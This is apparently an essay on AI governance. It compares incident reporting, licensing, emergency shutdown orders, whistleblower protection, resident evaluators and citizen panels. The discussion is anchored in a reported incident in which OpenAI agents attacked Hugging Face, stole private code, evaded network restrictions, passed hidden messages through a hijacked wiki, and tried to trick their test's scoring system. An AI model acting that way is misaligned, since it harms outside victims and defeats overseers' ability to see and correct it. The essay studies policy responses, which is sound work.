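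Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the attack. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that it did, but that similar incidents in future might not be reportable. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters points to the EU AI Act's exemption for pre-market testing. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O’Brien found no US federal duty to report incidents involving internal models. They think the attack probably also fell below the reporting thresholds in California, New York and Illinois.

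In a second incident, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German wiki for two months and used it to pass messages, making about 18,000 posts. OpenAI confirmed the incident only on September 5, after outside researchers had found it, although its leaders had known for weeks. The company also sent the Commission a report, but according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, a spokesperson would not say when. The EU's code of practice sets reporting deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm, but no obvious deadline for cases where an agent misbehaves without causing measurable harm.

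### Collingridge's dilemma and the pacing problem

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why public measures are hard to time well. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people and businesses depend on it that change is slow and expensive. He advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, because better prediction would rarely be possible.

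Collingridge's dilemma would exist even if legislatures worked quickly, whereas the pacing problem is the claim that technology changes faster than the law that governs it. Gary Marchant, an American law professor, and colleagues set out this claim in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011). The UN's scientific panel on AI reached a similar conclusion in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *UN’s first global AI science panel warns the window to govern* (2026).

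Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, call the mismatch "structural, not temporary". They cite an essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares talking to regulators with talking to Treebeard, the ancient creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to greet another tree. Yoshino and Lemos sit on the board that reviews Meta's content decisions, and they recommend similar bodies for AI. This gives them some reason to stress how slow legislation is, although they and Amodei also want laws.

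Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, argued in *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007) that talk of law falling behind conflates several problems. A new activity may need a new rule, or an old rule may apply uncertainly, cover too much or too little, or no longer serve its purpose. Her distinction applies to the AI Act, whose exemption for testing may leave the stage at which OpenAI lost control outside the Act's coverage. Passing the Act sooner would not necessarily have changed that exemption.

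### What causes the delays

Private information mostly delays the public in finding out what happened. Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology companies, noted that the public was relying on OpenAI's own account of why its model attacked. Hugging Face published its own technical findings on July 29, but it could not examine what had happened inside OpenAI. OpenAI did give two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, but it asked them to examine only July 7–13 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), which excluded the decisions staff had made in May and June.

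Once a regulator has the information, it needs specialists who understand it, and the AI Office has few. Better funding would shorten this delay, though the companies can pay the same specialists far more.

Veto points and due process mostly delay the step of making a measure binding, but for different reasons. Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of California's first bill caused a year's delay because one official disagreed with the legislature. The Commission's case against Google took 28 months partly because the company had a right to see the allegations and answer them. Removing a veto point makes both good and bad laws easier to pass, but mistakes become more likely in every case without the right to reply.

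Questions of jurisdiction can cause delay at any stage. European officials may have to argue about whether the AI Act covers an internal test before they can consider whether the test was safe. The attack also involved companies and servers in more than one country. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, says such incidents are often international and likely to recur (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

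Lobbying and lack of political will are hard to tell apart, because a legislator who drops a bill seldom admits yielding to a lobbyist. But legislatures can move much faster when they want to. The Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses in November 2025, and Parliament gave its final approval on June 16, 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions (Matheson, *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act*, 2026). The postponement took seven months, compared with 37 for the original Act. Procedure alone can't explain so large a gap, even though changing dates is easier than writing a law.

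### How far the law really lags

Some existing laws apply to a new model from the day of its release. In March 2023, ten days after ChatGPT leaked some users' information, Italy's data protection authority used a privacy law older than ChatGPT to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked Italian users and restored the service about a month later, after making changes. The case is a good counterexample to the pacing problem, but a narrow one, because privacy law gives a regulator no general power over dangerous capabilities.

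Liability can influence a company even before a court rules, as the lawsuits over teenagers' deaths may have done at Character.AI. But it deters a company only if the company expects victims to discover who harmed them, and Hugging Face learned who was responsible from OpenAI. The EU has also withdrawn a proposed directive on AI liability. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Benifei said the withdrawal left gaps and argued for a new European approach.

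Governments have acted within days in other fields. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, China grounded the model the next day and the United States followed on March 13. In March 2023, regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank two days after it announced heavy losses. In both cases the danger was obvious, and the regulator already had the legal power to act and knew which company to give orders to. The attack on Hugging Face met none of those conditions at first.

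New York's governor imposed a one-year moratorium on data-centre permits in the summer of 2026, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). The governor could do this because developers need permits to build. OpenAI needed no permit to run its tests, so officials could not block them in this way.

Some delay is useful. According to early accounts, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. Five weeks after the disclosure, METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce answers and were mainly trying to trick the scoring system. If legislators had written a law in the first week, they could easily have aimed it at the wrong problem. The Kill Switch bill may be an example, since it might not have covered the attack that prompted it.

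This is a good reason to take months over a permanent rule, but not to wait that long before asking a company for documents or temporarily halting a test.

### Delays in the law and delays by choice

The law fixes some delays, such as the AI Act's grace period, the 18 months in the draft SAFE AI Act, and the year between Alphabet's shareholder votes. Nobody can shorten these periods in an emergency unless the law provides a faster procedure.

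Other delays are choices, even when a procedure makes them look inevitable. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes how the AI Office's powers escalate in sequence, but the AI Act sets no minimum time for each step.

By late November the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, including some about reports that new models are harder to monitor, but had not announced an evaluation of their models. The Commission chose to ask questions first, which may have been sensible because evaluators need to know what to look for. Civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged the EU in an open letter, summarised by Uuk, to go further, with evaluations, market removal and fines if necessary.

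Governments can also miss deadlines. EU countries had until August 2025 to name a contact point for the national authorities that enforce other parts of the AI Act. Only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026), which cites a European Parliament briefing. In the United States, Congress has chosen not to create a federal duty to report incidents, and it can change that choice.

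### What a late measure cannot undo

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that people can control an irreversible decision only before its consequences become permanent. A delay therefore matters more when a decision can't be reversed.

A late order can still stop a model that runs only on its developer's computers, because the company can switch it off, but the order does nothing about harm already done. A company can also lock away a model it has finished training, as OpenAI did with the research model mainly responsible for the attack. But if staff have already used a model to build its successor, locking it away does not remove its influence on the newer model.

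An attack on somebody else is harder to reverse. OpenAI's agents downloaded four private code repositories from Hugging Face and copied some private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face could replace its stolen passwords and take the data down, but it could not get back any copies strangers had made.

Publishing a model's weights is the clearest case. Because no order can recall the copies, it would have to bind the company before publication.

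## Ways to bring public authority in before the decision

A public body can give a company a binding order before the company publishes a model only if it already has the power to do so and learns of the danger in time. Legislators can create such powers in advance, as they have for drugs, aircraft and banks. Companies and researchers have also asked members of the public to help write the rules that models follow.

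| Legal design | Who decides | What binds the company | Speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | A regulator | No training or release without approval | Weeks to a year | Slow or compliant reviewers |
| Automatic threshold | Legislators, in advance | Duties that start when a company or model crosses a line | Immediate | The line measures the wrong thing |
| Expiry date | Legislators, on a fixed date | The rule lapses unless they renew it | Years | Deadlock ends a useful rule |
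| Emergency order | A regulator, then a judge | An immediate halt | Hours to days | Officials learn too late or hesitate |
| Incident report | The company, under a legal definition | A duty to tell the regulator | 48 hours in California's proposal | Staff misjudge what they see |
| Protected whistleblowing | An employee | A ban on retaliation | As soon as somebody speaks | Fear of dismissal |
| Resident evaluator | Outsiders working inside the company | Whatever their contract or a law provides | Days | The company chooses and pays them |
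| Licensed inspector | A private firm under state supervision | Public standards, if inspection is compulsory | Weeks to months | Inspectors need to keep their clients |

### Licences

Nobody may sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finds it safe and effective. For a new type of drug, the agency aims to decide within about a year of the application, or about eight months for priority drugs. In 1960 and 1961 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly refused to approve thalidomide because the evidence was inadequate. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies in other countries.

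Drug reviewers also make mistakes, approving some harmful drugs and delaying some useful ones. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker withdrew it five years later after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. During the AIDS epidemic, protesters said patients were dying because reviews were slow, and the agency created faster routes. Fees from drug companies now pay for much of the reviewing, which has shortened the wait but gives critics a reason to doubt the FDA's independence. In 2021 it approved Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug that none of its outside advisers had voted to support.

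A year-long review is too slow for a company that plans to release a new version every ten weeks. An AI regulator would also have weaker evidence than the FDA gets from clinical trials. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very hard to predict from a test how a model will behave in other settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said evaluations become less accurate as systems become more complex. A regulator issuing licences would therefore catch some dangerous models, but not all.

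The government could also require a licence before training, which would cover models that a company never releases. At that stage the regulator would have no finished model to test, so it could check only the company's security, its testing plan and its ability to stop the run. California's vetoed SB 1047 would not have required a licence, but according to a California Assembly analysis, developers would have needed written safety protocols before training, as well as the ability to shut a model down.

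### Automatic thresholds and expiry dates

With a threshold, nobody has to make a hard decision in a crisis. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices move by an amount fixed in advance. Similarly, American law has since 1991 required regulators to restrict a bank as its capital falls through set levels, and normally to take it over within 90 days once the capital is almost gone.

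A threshold rule works only if it measures the right thing. Silicon Valley Bank still counted as well capitalised when depositors rushed to withdraw their money in March 2023, because the official capital figure left out most of the losses on its bonds. The EU's threshold of 10^25 training operations could fail in a similar way, since developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing. A threshold based on dangerous skills would be more relevant, but it would require testing models for those skills first.

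Legislators can let a regulator update the threshold, although California chose not to. While SB 53 was in the legislature, its sponsors raised the revenue at which a developer counts as large from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust the law's coverage, according to another California Assembly analysis. A state department now recommends changes once a year, which take effect only if the legislature passes them.

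An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider an outdated rule, but they may let a good rule lapse by accident. In July 2023 Congress failed to renew the federal programme for securing dangerous chemical plants, and the programme's inspectors lost their authority. Legislators writing AI rules could reduce this risk by putting the expiry date on the threshold and keeping the emergency power permanent. Each emergency order should still lapse within weeks unless a judge extends it.

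### Emergency orders

In November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom's administration proposed letting California halt dangerous AI models. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. An order to halt a model would take effect at once, and the developer could ask a judge to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed.

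This proposal would give officials the power to shut down an AI system when the company refused to contain it. Unlike Anthropic's leaked draft bill, it would not require them to convince a court first. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that legislators can introduce bills from December 7, and that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with them on "real shutdown authority".

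Aviation shows that a regulator can have the legal power to prevent a disaster and still not use it in time. In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. An internal analysis by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that December estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on one, and grounded them only three days after a second crash, in Ethiopia, killed another 157 people. The FAA had the legal power and a warning, but it relied heavily on Boeing, whose employees did much of the certification work on the agency's behalf.

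An AI regulator might hesitate for the same reasons. It might also find out too late, as happened with the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was already stopping the tests by the time it told the public, so an emergency order would have achieved little.

### Reports and whistleblowers

Newsom's expert panel wants companies to report critical incidents within 48 hours, instead of the usual 15 days under SB 53. OpenAI staff noticed the unauthorised messages in late May. If a 48-hour rule had covered agents that evade network restrictions, California might have heard about OpenAI's agents in early June, more than a month before the attack.

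However, the staff did not understand how serious the messages were, so a duty to report "critical" incidents might not have prompted them to act. A better rule would list events that staff can recognise, such as an agent reaching a network it should not, and let the regulator judge their importance. The regulator would receive many trivial reports, but it could look for patterns across companies. SB 53 already requires a way for members of the public to report incidents, according to the California Legislature. This helps when a victim notices an attack before the developer does.

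Employees may see a danger that their managers decide not to report. The panel wants to extend California's whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. That protection should also cover conversations with approved evaluators. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Whoever is right, an employee who has to wait a year for a court to rule on a dismissal is not well protected.

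### Resident evaluators and licensed inspectors

Evaluators who work inside a company can spot problems without waiting for a report. OpenAI began a pilot with Apollo Research and others in November. Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first resident evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work and has had a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that resident evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

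An auditor may be less independent when it also earns consulting fees from the company it audits. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned more from Enron for consulting than for auditing, and it approved accounts that proved badly misleading. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a public board to inspect auditors and by barring them from selling many other services to the companies they audit.

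Secrecy also limits what evaluators can do for the public. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that, as late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic says that evaluators it has already worked with now decide what to publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. The companies have a legitimate fear that evaluators will pass trade secrets to rivals, but the public may need the same information to judge a model's risk.

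California's proposal would have evaluators give the state their unredacted findings. The state could then publish a summary that explains any omissions, which would protect trade secrets without letting the company decide what counts as one.

Public employees can also grow too close to the companies they supervise. In 2009 the finance scholar David Beim reviewed bank supervision for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and found that examiners, many of whom worked inside the banks, deferred to them too much. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Rotating examiners and setting deadlines for acting on warnings would help prevent such deference and delay.

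California will soon supervise private inspectors. Two laws that Newsom signed on September 9, 2026 create a register of AI auditors and a higher, optional status for "independent verification organizations". Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* sets out the main rules:

- From 2029, only registered auditors may check whether an AI system's controls comply with state law.
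- Auditors may not review their own earlier work or have interests likely to impair their objectivity.
- They must keep their reports and records for ten years.
- The state must publish its criteria for the higher status by May 1, 2027.

The laws do not require any developer to hire an auditor, but a court may take an audit into account if somebody sues over harm from a model. This gives a company some reason to commission an audit, but also to choose a lenient auditor. Newsom's panel would address this by making testing compulsory and considering whether the state, rather than the company, should assign the auditors. Rif Saurous of the evaluation group METR told California senators that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs.

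OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up their own body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to coordinate testing and incident reports. They say they modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises American stockbrokers. Austin (2026) points out in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that the stockbrokers' body works because the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it, but no agency oversees the new one. Bank supervision also began as an agreement among banks, so a voluntary body could be a useful first step if legislators later gave a regulator power over it.

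### One release by two routes

Suppose a developer finishes training a model on March 1 and wants to release it on April 1. The model has a flaw that lets users switch off its refusals and get help breaking into hospital networks. In the first column below, the law requires a licence with a 60-day review, while in the second, the state can only issue an emergency order.

| Date | Licence | Emergency order |
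|---|---|---|
| March 1 | The company applies and the review begins | The company begins its final tests |
| April 1 | The review continues | The company releases the model |
| April 8 | Inspectors find the flaw | Criminals use the flaw against a hospital |
| April 10 | | The company reports the attack |
| April 11 | | The state orders a halt and the company cuts off access |
| April 28 | | A judge upholds the order, as quickly as a judge ruled on Anthropic's request in March 2026 |
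| April 30 | The regulator refuses approval until the company fixes the flaw | |
| May 30 | The company releases the repaired model | The company restores access to the repaired model |

The licence would have prevented the attack on the hospital, while the emergency order would have left the model available for ten days. If the model had been safe, however, the licence would have delayed its release by a month and the emergency order would have done no harm.

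The licence is worth the delay if *p* × *q* × *H* is greater than *D*, where *p* is the chance that a model is dangerous, *q* is the chance that reviewers notice the danger, *H* is the harm that would occur before an emergency order could stop it, and *D* is the loss from delaying one model. If one model in 100 is dangerous and reviewers catch half of those, the harm has to be more than 200 times the loss from the delay.

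If a chatbot runs on the company's own computers, a quick order may keep *H* fairly low. If the company publishes the model's weights, *H* includes everything that people later do with copies nobody can withdraw. The case for a licence is therefore much stronger for publishing the weights of a very capable model than for a routine chatbot update. It is also strong for any model that could do catastrophic damage within days, because a court hearing afterwards would be of little use.

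Under both routes, the company could have used the model internally throughout March. A release licence would not cover internal use, so the law would need a separate check before that use begins. Newsom's panel also wants the state to be able to cap the use of AI to design its own successors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

### How much power a public panel has

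Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, describe a scale for how much power an organisation has handed to a democratic process. Applied to the release of a model, the levels would work as follows:

- **Level 0:** the company decides alone.
- **Level 1:** a public panel advises when the company asks it to.
- **Level 2:** the panel's decision takes effect unless the company vetoes it under rules set beforehand.
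- **Level 3:** the panel's decision binds the company.
- **Level 4:** a binding process starts automatically, for example whenever a model passes a danger threshold.
- **Level 5:** democratic bodies also decide when and how to hold such processes.

A company can be at different levels for different decisions. It might let the public write binding rules on how a chatbot discusses religion but decide alone when to release the next model. A higher level is not always better, because a badly informed panel with binding power could do serious harm. Ovadya and colleagues therefore also assess whether participants are representative and informed, whether the company can bind itself, and whether the public trusts the process.

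| Experiment | Participants | Level | Known effect on training or release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI (Anthropic, 2023) | 1,002 US adults | 1 | Anthropic used one clause to train a public model |
| Democratic inputs grants (OpenAI, 2023) | Ten research teams | 1 | None |
| Collective alignment (OpenAI, 2025) | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | 1 | OpenAI agreed to change some rules for its models' behaviour |
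| Community Forums (Meta) | Representative panels | 1 | None |
| Oversight Board (Meta) | Appointed experts | 4 on posts, 1 on policy | None |

OpenAI kept the final decision in its two exercises, so their ratings follow from the definitions. Ovadya and colleagues assigned the other ratings. None of these exercises is known to have changed a decision to release a model.

### What the participation experiments did

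*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, in which 1,002 Americans could propose rules for an AI and vote on each other's proposals. The sample matched the adult population by age, gender, income and region, but left out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants cast 38,252 votes on statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things."

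The researchers wanted rules that different kinds of people supported, so they sorted participants into two groups according to how they voted. They scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed, the statement would score 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723. If everyone in one group but only half of the other agreed, it would score 0.5. They chose the cut-off so that the public's constitution would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's.

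The experiment compared two models that differed only in their constitutions, one using the public's and the other Anthropic's. The model with the public's constitution scored 72.3% on a general knowledge test and 85.6% on a mathematics test, compared with 72.4% and 85.2% for the one with Anthropic's constitution. The public's model showed less bias, but its answers were two to three percentage points less representative of both conservative and liberal Americans' political opinions, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often.

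These results don't show that the model obeyed the public's rules, because the researchers could not measure that directly. The researchers also removed proposals that would not work as training principles, such as one that AI should report illegal activity. Participants could influence how a chatbot talks, but nobody asked them whether Anthropic should train or release it.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the method is a kind of majority rule. The scoring system partly answers this, because strong opposition from either group would block a proposal. But it protects only groups that can be identified from voting patterns. If a rule matters mainly to disabled people, and they are spread across both groups, the majority in each can still outvote them.

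OpenAI's grants went to ten teams testing ways to consult the public. The Odyssean Institute, which promotes its own method of public deliberation, criticises the programme as purely advisory and disconnected from OpenAI's release decisions. It also argues that participants in Anthropic's experiment knew too little about AI, citing proposals such as "AI should be more convenient". That is a fair criticism of a quick online vote, but it applies less to longer panels where experts brief the participants.

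OpenAI went somewhat further in *Collective alignment* (2025), in which about 1,000 people ranked different answers to sensitive questions. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave, and its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. After internal review, OpenAI adopted some changes to the Model Spec, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not ask the participants whether the final changes reflected what they meant. However, OpenAI had a reasonable argument for not simply doing what they preferred, because they had judged individual answers without weighing wider effects, such as large-scale political persuasion.

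Meta's Community Forums are closer to real deliberation. For a 2023 forum, Meta and Stanford University brought together about 1,500 people from four countries to discuss how chatbots should behave. But Meta decided what to do with their advice.

### The Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board has real power over a narrow set of decisions. Meta set it up to review what the company removes from Facebook and Instagram, and funds it through a trust whose money the company cannot take back. If the board orders Meta to restore or remove a post, Meta must do so unless that would break the law. Yoshino and Lemos, who are board members, write that the board has issued more than 200 such decisions and that Meta has adopted about 75% of the board's more than 300 recommendations in whole or in part. The 75% figure is the board's own count.

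In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. Meta's Oversight Board later criticised the company for announcing the changes hastily and outside its normal procedure. The changes affected millions of posts, but the board could not overturn them because it could overrule Meta only on individual posts.

An AI company could easily copy this arrangement by letting an outside board rule on individual chatbot answers while executives decided which models to release. To be useful for release decisions, the board would need binding power over them and advance notice of each one, and it would have to decide quickly. The Oversight Board allows up to 90 days for an ordinary case, which is longer than the interval OpenAI planned between Astra and its successor, but it can decide urgent cases in 30 days or less.

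Yoshino and Lemos recommend that any such board for AI have guaranteed funding and members whom the company cannot dismiss without cause. The Oversight Board shows that a company will accept these terms for decisions where losing would do it little harm, but nobody has yet shown that a company would accept them for a product worth billions of dollars.

### Giving a citizens' council some leverage

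In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly chosen Americans. After three months of training, they would choose three constitutions for AI models from proposals by companies, researchers and any member of the public who had collected 100,000 signatures. Federal contracts could then require companies to supply models trained on one of the three. The choices would last two years, but CAISI, the government's AI testing body, could call the council back if new capabilities made a constitution inadequate.

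The contracts would give the council more influence than any company-run panel has had. But a company could decline them, and even one that complied would still decide when to release its models. The council would also depend on training materials from experts in government and industry. Frazier's proposal could reduce this dependence by letting critics of both contribute. Because the executive branch controls contracts, a president could also exempt the most important buyers, such as the military.

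The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* suggests giving an outside organisation a more direct power, a "golden share" that would let it stop specified violations of a company's mission. If a citizens' council held the share, members of the public could block a release without winning a shareholder vote. The company would have to agree to this, and its founders would probably try to define the violations narrowly. The council would also need expert staff and early access to test results, or it would be voting on a model it knew little about.

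### Objections to these designs

Companies can capture their regulator because they have more money and expertise and can offer its staff better jobs. The best response is for the state to make capture harder by assigning inspectors, publishing the reasons for its decisions and stopping officials from moving straight to the companies they supervise. Capture remains possible even then, as the FDA and the FAA show, but a company that judges its own model has a conflict of interest from the start.

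A panel of a hundred people cannot represent everyone a model affects, and people with free time are more likely to take part. Random selection, pay and childcare would reduce this bias. The panel would not replace elections.

**Barriers for small developers.** A large company can afford legal and audit costs that would ruin a start-up. Legislators can exempt companies below a certain size, as SB 53 largely does, but a small company might still build a dangerous model. A better approach would be to base the heaviest duties on what a model can do and have the state pay for a small developer's first test.

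**Foreign competition.** A short review would reduce a country's lead only slightly, and the power to issue an emergency order would not reduce it unless officials used it. Neither would stop a foreign company from publishing a dangerous model, so countries would also need to inspect each other. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to let each other's inspectors visit missile sites. Copies of a model are much harder to count than missiles, but inspectors could start with the large data centres that train models.

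**Government abuse.** Officials could abuse a licensing power, but they can already pressure companies without one. Austin reports that in September 2026 President Trump threatened AI companies with the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow development. A power only to stop or restrict models, with published reasons and a prompt hearing, would leave officials less discretion than they have when they make such threats. Governor Newsom may run for president, so a specialist agency rather than the governor should have the power to issue emergency orders.
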